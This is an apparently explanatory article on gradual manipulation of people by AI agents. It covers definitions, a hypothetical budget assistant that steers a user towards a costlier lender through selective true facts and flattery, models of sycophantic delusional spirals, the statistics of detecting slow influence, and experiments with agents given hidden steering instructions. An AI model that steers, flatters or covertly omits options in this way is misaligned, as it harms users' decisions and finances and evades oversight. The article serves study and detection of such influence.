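# Gradual manipulation of people by AI agents: how it can be detected and corrected across long periods and many agents

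## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Gradual manipulation is manipulation spread over many conversations, each of which may look harmless alone. Concern about it has grown with AI agents, systems that pursue a task over several steps, often with a memory of their user and the ability to take actions such as sending messages or buying things. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers draw the line between manipulation and persuasion in different places. Persuasion is usually said to change someone's mind by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation hides its aim or gets around the person's judgement. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) draws roughly this line and warns that people easily conflate the two. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers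 still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

The disagreement now matters in practice because assistants can remember what they learn about a user from one conversation to the next, and some act on their users' behalf. Meta unveiled a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI announced its own, called Dots, three weeks later. Muse can fill in forms, send emails and book travel, according to Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse*, and it keeps running after its user leaves the app. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* reported that Dots can connect to about 4,000 apps. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, which Forlini (2026) presents in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* as part of a contest with Meta. Muse had reached the top of Apple's and Google's app stores within weeks of its launch, according to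 Hindustan Times.

### The lender case

Suppose a woman named Ruth has $8,000 of credit-card debt and an AI assistant that looks after her household budget. In March she asks it how to pay off the debt. It compares three lenders accurately and lists a firm called Northgate first. Everything the assistant tells her is true, but over the next six months and some forty sessions it keeps mentioning Northgate. It uses Northgate as the example when Ruth asks what an origination fee is, puts it in the first row of a table, and remarks that borrowers like its app. When she writes in June that the debt keeps her awake, the assistant dwells on how fast Northgate pays out. More than once it tells her that she is good with money. In September she takes Northgate's three-year loan at 12%. She had mentioned her credit union in the first session, but the assistant never brought it up again. The credit union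 would have charged 9%, saving her about $400.

The story leaves open why the assistant leaned towards Northgate. Perhaps the provider (the company that runs the assistant and holds its conversation records) earns a fee for each referral and instructed the assistant to favour Northgate. Or perhaps nobody gave such an instruction, and training happened to reward conversations that ended with a settled decision and a contented user. The definitions of manipulation differ on whether the cause matters.

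### Hidden influence, damaged reasoning, trickery and pressure

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was influencing them. The weaknesses may be common to most people, such as a tendency to be swayed by the first number they hear, or personal, such as a particular fear or an empty bank account. The paper gives an example close to Ruth's case, in which a bank aims advertisements for high-interest loans at financially desperate people.

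Persuasion and coercion fall on the same side of this line because both are open. Coercion leaves a person with only one rational option, and the person usually knows it. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is one of several ways to manipulate someone. Ruth's case therefore depends on what she could have found out. She knows that the assistant recommends lenders, but not that her credit union disappeared from the comparisons after March, and she would have to reread half a year of chat to notice. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the omission is manipulation if a referral fee and an instruction were behind it, but not if nobody intended it.

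Other philosophers locate the problem in what happens to the target's reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains why this view has been hard to state. If manipulation must bypass deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then almost nothing qualifies, not even a guilt trip, because its target is still deliberating. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Later versions therefore say that manipulation makes deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo argues that it exploits a person's very capacity to act on reasons to make the person fall short of them.

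Renzo's version fits Ruth fairly well, since she compared options carefully throughout and the partial comparisons relied on that habit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the difficulty that there are many notions of a reason, and someone has to say which one counts. Ruth had reason to want the cheapest loan, and she also had reason to want to sleep. If a quick payout was worth $400 to her, the June reply tracked one of her reasons.

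In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if too much of it goes to something that hardly bears on the choice. Northgate's popular app is manipulative by the norm for attention. This trickery account is a poor fit for nagging and emotional blackmail, where nobody is fooled. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described some manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Noggle tries to combine the two views in his 2025 "Mistake Account", in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice that goes against the person's own better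 judgement. He has yet to convince his critics that pressure always works through the second kind of mistake, weakness of will.

Defenders of the trickery view disagree about what makes a belief or emotion faulty, and the disagreement matters when the influencer is a machine. Some say the manipulator must consider the belief or emotion faulty, while others apply an objective standard. Applying the first standard to Ruth's assistant requires showing that the system internally represented the credit union as the better choice and steered her away from it, whereas applying the objective standard requires only comparing the two interest rates.

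### Accounts made for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four criteria from which a definition of manipulation could be built, but does not settle on one.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward (or lowers the loss) that the system receives in training. To make this precise, the paper borrows causal influence diagrams, which are graphs linking a system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the quantity that training maximises. There is an incentive to control a variable X if a path runs from the system's actions to that quantity through X. For Ruth's assistant the path would be

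reply → Ruth's opinion of Northgate → loan → reward,

where the reward could be the referral fee or just a good rating from a user with one worry fewer. If each arrow is real, the incentive exists. It doesn't follow that the system acts on it, because training may have been too short or the data too thin for it to learn how.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. For harm, they cite a counterfactual test, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

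All four criteria are hard to apply. Incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, nor is it strictly necessary, since a system with random settings could, very improbably, behave manipulatively. To apply covertness, we have to specify what Ruth must be unaware of. She knows she is talking to an AI system that gives advice, but not how its makers trained it. Asking her whether she noticed any steering is a poor test, because people tend to say yes to such questions. Harm has to be judged against how Ruth would have changed without the influence. Comparing her with how she was in March would be wrong, because people's views about borrowing change in six months anyway, sometimes for the better. The baseline could be Ruth with no assistant, with a search engine or with a competitor's assistant, and Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing among these involves an implicit value judgement.

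*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outcome harm, which comes from the result of influence, from process harm, which comes from the way the influence works. Manipulation always causes process harm because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, whatever happens afterwards. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, sound arguments for a healthier diet may start someone on the way to an eating disorder. In Ruth's case, the $400 is outcome harm and the lopsided comparisons are process harm. The process harm would remain even if the credit union had raised its own rate to 12% the day before she signed, which would have eliminated the outcome harm.

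Their definition concerns outputs. Manipulative outputs are likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; they do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and they are likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decisions. Nothing in it mentions intent. (The paper also uses "persuasion" for the whole field, manipulation included, so that its "rational persuasion" is what most people would call persuasion.)

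*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) has since used this split to measure manipulation. It counts manipulative cues in a model's replies as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether people's beliefs or behaviour changed. A provider that removes such cues from its model's replies may therefore leave the model's influence largely unchanged. Lawmakers also have to choose between process and outcome. The EU's AI Act, for example, focuses mainly on outcomes and requires that significant harm has occurred or is likely.

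Results are hard to interpret when a study doesn't separate manipulation from persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift of opinion in a human or a model as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so an honest argument and a trick would earn the same score. Six AI models scored between 82% and 99% in its experiment on reversing attitudes.

### Four hard cases

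Small changes to Ruth's story lead the accounts to different verdicts on whether she was manipulated. Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, since few of the sources discuss these exact situations.

| Account | True but selective answer | Open emotional pressure | Flattery nobody designed | User approves later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation if intended and hard to notice | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Verdict unchanged |
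| Worse reasoning (Gorin, Renzo) | Manipulation if deliberate | Manipulation if it deliberately pulls her away from her reasons | Not manipulation | Verdict unchanged |
| Trickery or pressure (Noggle) | Manipulation if it skews attention | Manipulation | Depends on whose standard applies | Verdict unchanged |
| Four criteria (Carroll and colleagues) | Turns on intent and covertness | Coercion, unless she assents | Incentive likely, intent unclear | Some evidence against harm |
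| Process and outcome (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Manipulation if it degrades the decision | Manipulation if it degrades the decision | Manipulation if it degrades the decision | Process harm remains |

On all of these accounts, true statements can still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. They would allow that this can even be deception, since the common definition requires an intention to cause a belief the sender thinks is false and doesn't require a false statement. But every answer includes some facts and omits others, and this can be blameless, as when an assistant leaves out the credit union because it has stopped making personal loans. That assistant differs from Ruth's in selecting facts by what matters to her question. A reader can't judge whether an assistant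 has done this without knowing what it left out.

Suppose the assistant writes that it has put a lot of work into the Northgate application and would be sad to see it wasted, and Ruth recognizes this as pressure. Susser and colleagues would say that visible pressure is one more thing she can weigh, and they suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at concealment. The hidden-influence account is weakest here, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss and people still commonly call them manipulation. Carroll and colleagues class influence that a person notices and does not assent to as coercion, but that fits no better. By the definition they cite, coercion leaves only one acceptable choice, and Ruth still has two other lenders. The pressure accounts more naturally classify the message as manipulation. If the assistant cannot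 feel sadness, the message also misrepresents its feelings, so it counts as manipulation under the trickery accounts too.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise without anyone planning it, because developers commonly train models on human approval, and people approve of being told that they are right. Sycophancy alone moves a user further in the direction they already lean, so it differs from steering someone towards a lender they had never heard of. In Ruth's case the compliments matter because they may lead her to check less. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy among the features that build trust, and note that trust helps sound argument and manipulation equally. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective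 hidden from the user, and allows that it can emerge from training without malicious instruction. The hidden objective would then be the user's approval, which is an unusual objective to hide, but Ruth cannot see it any more than she could see a referral contract.

Finally, suppose that in December Ruth says she is glad she took the loan. Carroll and colleagues see some promise in asking people whether they approve of a change after it has happened, because the verdict then depends on what users say they want rather than on what a researcher thinks is good for them. But by then Ruth has been influenced for six months. She may also approve of the loan without approving of how she came to choose it. Susser and colleagues hold that people who discover manipulation feel played, which suggests it would be better to ask Ruth after showing her the whole record, with the credit union's rate beside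 Northgate's.

Ruth may still be glad it happened. Many philosophers would accept that the manipulation did her good on balance but still hold that there was a moral reason to help her some other way. Others doubt that her autonomy suffered at all. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown by experiment. Ruth's approval is therefore decent evidence that the outcome was good, but weak evidence that the way she was influenced was acceptable.

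### Systems whose intentions are in dispute

The hidden-influence account of manipulation requires intent, as do the accounts of Gorin, Renzo and Noggle (1996). El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definition. Akbulut and colleagues build on that work but put the word "deliberately" back into the definition. They then measure cues and effects, neither of which depends on intent.

Even between people, the requirement of intent is looser than it sounds. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for someone to aim at getting their way and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts, without consciously meaning to. For algorithms and AI systems, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several options. One could drop the requirement, keep it and conclude that machines do not manipulate,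 or say that they manipulate in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes a middle position, that manipulation is influence exerted without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the person. One could also trace the fault to designers who took too little care.

A strict requirement of intent is hard to apply in practice. One proposal that Carroll and colleagues review counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better, given its model of the world. Nobody can simply read off a language model's goals or its model of the world. Another approach is to look at behaviour, such as whether the assistant would switch to something else that moved Ruth towards Northgate if she stopped responding to talk of quick payouts. A system that adapts to keep its influence looks like one that plans, and an outsider with access could test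 for that adaptation.

Leaving intent out of the definition also causes a problem, because a definition based on effects alone might wrongly count a single pushy sentence, produced at random, as manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, without suggesting that the system reasons as a human does. That seems the most workable reading for anyone who has to detect and correct manipulation. Ruth needs protection from the tilt towards Northgate whatever caused it. The cause matters when the provider comes to fix the tilt, because the provider can delete an instruction in a minute but may have to retrain the model to remove an incentive built into training.

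### What "gradual" adds

A reviewer who opens Ruth's fourteenth session finds an accurate table with Northgate in the first row. That alone doesn't show bias, because some lender has to be first, and the same is true of the thirteenth and fifteenth sessions. But suppose ten of the sessions compared the same three lenders, and Northgate came first in all ten. If the order were random, that would happen once in 59,049 times. A reviewer can detect this bias only by looking at the sessions together.

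So the property that makes a case manipulation may belong to the whole series of conversations and not to any one of them. Each of the accounts can allow for this, though they were mostly written with single acts in mind. The repetition is hidden from Ruth, though she can see every mention of Northgate. The norm about attention applies to how attention is distributed over six months. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments", but their definition applies to outputs, and it covers Ruth's case only if it is applied to the set of outputs rather than to each one. A system's incentives also change with the length of time it optimises over. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot make a user addicted in one step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could try to shift the user little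 by little.

A pattern of recommendations doesn't prove manipulation. If Northgate had always been the cheapest lender, an honest adviser would have put it first every time, and Ruth's drift (a slow change in beliefs, values or habits) towards it would be ordinary persuasion. Gorin's idea about tracking reasons can help distinguish the two. Suppose Northgate charged 8% in March and raised its rate to 12% in June. An adviser that follows the reasons would start recommending another lender. If its replies stay the same after June, the recommendations weren't based on the rate. A single transcript can't show this, because it contains only one set of facts. A provider could rerun one session with different rates, but that would test the system without showing how half a year of accumulated memory had affected the advice.

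Judging a whole series of sessions also requires access to all of them. Ruth sees the sessions one at a time and forgets most of them. The provider has them all, but it may be the party that earns the fee. If Ruth also uses another company's shopping agent that happens to favour Northgate, the relevant sessions are split between two companies and neither has the full series.

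## Why slow influence is hard to recognise: models and arithmetic

Ruth's assistant may have leaned towards Northgate without any instruction, because ordinary training can reward a system for changing its user. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Suppose the reward is the user's approval, or the time she spends in the app, and training maximises the total over many steps. The system's replies affect the user's tastes and beliefs, which in turn determine how much reward is available later. An assistant rewarded for Ruth's contentment can therefore increase its reward either by finding her a cheaper loan or by getting her to care less about the price.

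Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two possible reasons for this in systems that choose what people watch or read: there may be more content for some tastes than others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Advertising can add to the incentive. OpenAI began selling ads inside ChatGPT in February 2026, and the trade publication PPC Land points out that longer conversations leave room for more ads.

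*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) analyses a one-step case in which a chatbot offers emotional support and is rewarded for engagement. The user is in a bad state with probability p, and finds talking to the chatbot worthwhile only if the chance of a bad state is at least x. If p = 0.2 and x = 0.5, she would never engage unprompted. The chatbot's best policy is to report a bad state whenever there is one, and also in a quarter of the cases where she is fine. Its reports are then right exactly half the time, which is just enough to make her engage, and engagement rises from zero to p/x, or 40%. Her expected payoff is the same with the false reports as without them, so a regulator looking for users who had been made worse off would find none.

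### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the argument to many steps. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which assumes that what counts as a good outcome never changes. Their version has five elements:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as which loans are on offer;
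- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, meaning anything that affects how they judge events (preferences, beliefs, moods);
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action;
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ, so that one event can be good for the person in March and bad for the same person in September.

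Their main example is a man called Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero, a system that shows him conspiracy theories at every one of T steps collects

−100 + 100(T − 1) = 100(T − 2).

This is negative for one step, zero for two, and positive for three or more. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though the original Bob would have objected to every step.

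The paper also proves a more general result about a person with two possible cognitive states and an action that moves them irreversibly from one to the other. If the long-run average reward available after the move is higher than the best available without it, any policy that maximises the person's moment-by-moment ratings over a long enough horizon will make the move. Researchers have since trained language models on simulated user approval to test whether training finds such policies.

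Keeping the planning horizon short helps only partly. It protects Bob and rules out any influence that takes more steps than the system can plan for, which should cover much slow manipulation. But a one-step calculation counts the immediate clicks that clickbait gets and leaves out the later loss of users' trust in the recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Bob's numbers aren't enough to show that converting him is wrong. The mathematics would be identical if the example were about a shy man who dreads joining a choir and then loves it. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same structure as their example can make the influence look desirable. A monitor (a person or program that checks for manipulation) could therefore have a perfect record of someone's ratings and still be unable to tell indoctrination from a good education.

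### Eight standards for acceptable influence

If preferences change, a designer has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, using Bob, the clickbait case and a third case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the third, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but doesn't pursue it, and he would hate the life if his assistant pushed him into it.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
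|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final | The person at the end | Rewards converting Bob, even in a single step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still make Derek a poet |
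| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if their preferences evolve exactly as they would have without the system | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
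| Unanimous ("ParetoUD") | Every version the person could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Allows nothing but inaction in Bob's case |

Standards that let a system act freely also allow some influence that most people would reject, and standards strict enough to prevent that influence tend to rule out teaching and therapy as well. Current practice is mostly permissive. Chatbot training on human feedback usually resembles the final standard, because people rate an answer after it has already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and hiding information can be understood as ways of getting high ratings.

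The unanimous standard works better for Ruth than for Bob. A full comparison that includes the credit union is probably at least as good as having no assistant for Ruth in March, Ruth in September, and any other version of her who still cares about money. The standard may therefore be usable for narrow tasks with a measurable goal, but close to useless for an assistant that discusses religion or whether to leave a husband. The eight verdicts come from toy examples in which the designer knows every version of the person and how each arises. According to the paper, this strengthens its conclusion, because the choice remains difficult even with complete knowledge.

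### Penalising shifts, and the baseline problem

Several of the standards refer to what the person would have become without the system. The 2022 recommender study had already tried to quantify this. It proposed that, before releasing a recommender, a company should estimate how it would shift users' preferences, check whether the shifts look acceptable, and, if they don't, train the recommender to avoid them.

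The estimate comes from a model trained on records of what users were shown and what they chose. The model infers each user's current preferences and then simulates how they would develop under a new recommender. To judge the result, the designer lists some "safe shifts", changes that seem unlikely to do harm, and treats large departures from them as suspect. The study used two. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The training objective then becomes

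engagement + ν₁ × (value of the same items under the initial preferences) + ν₂ × (their value under the random-recommender preferences),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each comparison matters. A recommender that creates a taste and then feeds it scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Ordinary long-horizon training earned 7.49 in engagement, but the items it led users to choose were worth −0.08 by the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the value by initial preferences rose to 6.21. The sum of the three terms rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but a rise was to be expected because the penalised system was trained to maximise this sum. Engagement fell by almost 30%, which the paper calls slight but a company that depends on engagement would notice. The simulation also made users more predictable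 when they had certain tastes, so the recommender could gain from manipulating them.

Using each simulated user's starting point as the baseline would have understated the engagement-trained recommender's influence. Users with the random recommender drifted in the opposite direction, and this baseline leaves out the drift that the engagement-trained recommender cancelled.

A conversational agent has no obvious equivalent of the random recommender, since nobody would use an assistant that answered at random. Comparing users with non-users may not work either, because if most people come to use agents, those who don't will be unusual in other ways. The 2024 paper acknowledges that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argues that designers should be more cautious in settings where it is harder to define.

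Records of real conversations have the same gap. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who developed delusions while using chatbots, to see whether the delusions would have unfolded similarly whatever the chatbot wrote. A statistical model in which the chatbot's messages influence the user's later ones fitted the logs much better than a model without that influence. The order of events is evidence of cause, but something unrecorded, such as a worsening illness, could affect what both the user and the chatbot write. The clinical paper *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily, and that this heavy use then makes their condition worse.

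A randomised trial provides a baseline by assigning some people to a different agent or to none. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, recommend more studies that follow people over time. They warn, however, that participants drop out and may talk differently if they know researchers are logging their conversations.

### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

It would be reassuring if slow influence worked only on careless people. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model to test this. A user wants to know the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, and she starts at 50-50. Each of 100 rounds has four steps:

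1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her belief. If she is 70% sure of yes, she states yes seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
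4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability on new evidence.

The chatbot has no view of its own to push. It only agrees with her.

A user who believes the chatbot is impartial multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 after each report, because 3/5 divided by 2/5 is 1.5. The paper counts a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she ever becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer. That takes twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones, since 1.5¹² is about 130 and 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1. The chance of this is below 0.8% with an impartial chatbot and 50% with one that always flatters. In the simulations, 10,000 for each setting, the chance was significantly higher even when the chatbot flattered only one time in ten. The paper cites a 2025 measurement of the flattery rate in leading models of the time, which was 50% to 70%.

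Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduces the number of spirals but doesn't end them. When the user states the wrong answer, a chatbot that always flatters but reports only true facts can support her unless both facts point to the truth, so it misleads her with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she states the right answer, it misleads her only if both facts point the wrong way, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. If she is 50-50 between the answers, these average 0.40, the same rate as for an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the wrong answer, over half of the reports point the wrong way, and she tends to move further from the truth. Three misleading reports in a row at the start are enough to make her that sure.

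A reviewer could not tell this chatbot from an honest one by counting how often the opening reports supported each side. The difference is in how the reports follow the user's opinions. Ruth's assistant is hard to recognise for the same reason, since every statement it made about Northgate was true.

Warning the user helps more. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user, who knows how a flattering chatbot chooses its reports and estimates π as she goes along. Her rate of catastrophic spirals is still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. It declines from about 0.6, because constant flattery is easy to spot. A flattering chatbot that sticks to true facts is harder for her to detect, and misleads her more often, than one that invents them. But with 10,000 runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. According to PPC Land,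 the charts for informed users only go up to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for users who suspect nothing, so within the model a warning removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase still affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

"Ideal" here means only that the unsuspecting user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about where her evidence comes from. Batista and Griffiths (2026) build a similar model around this assumption in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, the chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's guess were right. They prove that the average belief across many such users stays where it started, while each user becomes more certain.

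They then asked 557 people to find the rule behind sets of three numbers, with an AI agent supplying further examples. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to give. Among people given examples chosen to confirm their guesses, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those given examples chosen to contradict them. This smaller difference could have been due to chance. The task took about five minutes, so the experiment tests the mechanism but not how its effects build up over a long period.

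Chandra and colleagues present their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That seems too strong, because the ideal user gets all her evidence from one chatbot for a hundred rounds, while a real person might ask a doctor or not listen. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) criticises the earlier models for using case studies and informal argument to explain how a user becomes delusional. In its own model, the strength of the feedback, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. If the user has no initial lean, belief settles back to neutral as long as a is below 2r, where r measures how readily the user moves between the two views. Above 2r, neutrality becomes unstable.

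With r = 0.5, the threshold for a is 1. The user settles at 50% confidence when a = 0.9, but at about 68% confidence in one answer or the other when a = 1.1, and about 90% when a = 2. If this is right, a provider could make its assistant slightly more agreeable with each update and see no effect on users' beliefs until one update changed them a lot. Strong outside evidence can bring the user back. But Ghosh and colleagues did not fit the model to data from people, so nobody knows where a real person's threshold lies.

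Clinicians doubt that flattery is the whole explanation. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesise that flattery combines with two other chatbot behaviours, imitating the user's language and tailoring content to their personal history, and that all three interact with the person's vulnerabilities. They say this still needs to be tested. *Technological folie à deux* also attributes part of the feedback to users' own cognitive and emotional biases, which the ideal user lacks by design.

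### Fifty sessions of a tenth of a point

An agent's effect on a person can be invisible even when it is perfectly steady. Suppose people rate their willingness to borrow from an online lender on a scale from 0 to 100. Mood and what they read that morning scatter each person's answers around their real view, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 10. If an agent raises the real view by 0.1 point per session, the shift after 50 sessions is 5 points, or half the SD.

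If Ruth is asked once before the sessions and once after, the difference between her answers has an SD of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, nearly three times the shift. A rise of 5 points or more would appear in 50% of the agent's users, but also in 36% of people whom nobody influenced, so we can't tell from her answers alone which group she belongs to. Asking her after every session and fitting a line through the fifty answers is hardly better, because the slope is 0.1 and its standard error (its expected sampling error) is almost as large, at 0.098. At this rate, the expected before-and-after change would take about 280 sessions to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A monitor could use a lower threshold, but most of its alarms would then be false where manipulation is rare.

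The provider could compare 1,000 users with 1,000 controls who don't use the agent. Averaging removes most of the scatter, and the difference between the two groups' average changes has a standard error of √(14.1²/1000 + 14.1²/1000) = 0.63. The shift divided by this error is z = 5/0.63, or about 7.9, far above the conventional threshold of 1.96. The expected difference would pass that threshold after only 13 sessions. The provider could therefore detect the influence within a few weeks, while Ruth could not establish it in years. The provider would learn that its agent influences users, but not whether the agent does so by giving good reasons or by leaving out the credit union.

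Suppose instead that agents from five providers each cause a fifth of the shift. One provider switches off its own agent for 1,000 people and leaves it on for another 1,000. The other four agents keep influencing both groups, so the groups differ by 1 point and z is about 1.6. An experiment of this size would miss the effect about two times in three. Detecting it four times in five would take about 3,100 people in each group.

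These figures assume that the scatter in a person's first answer is independent of the scatter in their second, that people's changes are independent of one another, that shifts add up without fading, and that every user moves in the same direction. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following values of z.

| Assumption | Whole shift | One provider's fifth |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 7.9 | 1.6 |
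| The scatter in a person's two answers has a correlation of 0.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| People belong to circles of 20 whose changes have a correlation of 0.05, with each circle in one group | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 5% of the accumulated shift fades between sessions | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Half of the users move up and half move down | 0 | 0 |

A flattering agent might produce the result in the last row, because it strengthens whatever lean each person already has. The average then stays the same, as in Batista and Griffiths' proof, so comparing averages misses the effect even if everyone has moved 5 points. Comparing the spread of the two groups' changes gives a z of only about 1.9. Researchers could detect the effect more easily if they had recorded which way each person leaned at the start.

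Researchers must also assign the agent at random. If people choose for themselves, those who were already becoming more favourable to online lenders may be the ones who sign up, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. Dropout can reintroduce the same bias into a trial that began with random assignment.

The five-provider case also assumes that each agent's effect stays the same when another is switched off. If people who lose one agent take their questions to the other four, the measured difference could shrink towards zero, and each provider could truthfully report that switching off its own agent changed nothing. If the effects do add up, and each provider runs its experiment on different people, the five estimates can be summed to give a total of 5 points with a standard error of 1.4, or a z of about 3.5.

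## Experiments with people, from one conversation to eight weeks

The usual randomised experiment on AI influence is a single conversation of about ten minutes. It measures how much an AI system can influence someone who is already paying attention, but gradual manipulation also depends on how much of that effect lasts until the next conversation and how often the subject comes up. A few research teams have had people talk to an assigned AI system for weeks, and their results are harder to reconcile than those of the short experiments.

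### Hidden aims in a single sitting

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people choices similar to Ruth's. Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, either about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional trouble, such as a conflict with someone. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third agent combined a hidden aim with established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

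In the money situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases after talking to either manipulative agent. With the neutral agent, they switched in 28% of cases according to the paper's results section and 36% according to its abstract, so the hidden aim added at least about 24 percentage points. In the emotional situations, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative agents and 13% with the neutral one. The tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, although they moved the ratings somewhat further in the money situations. A company might therefore be able to steer its customers just by telling its agent what to sell, without giving it any tactics.

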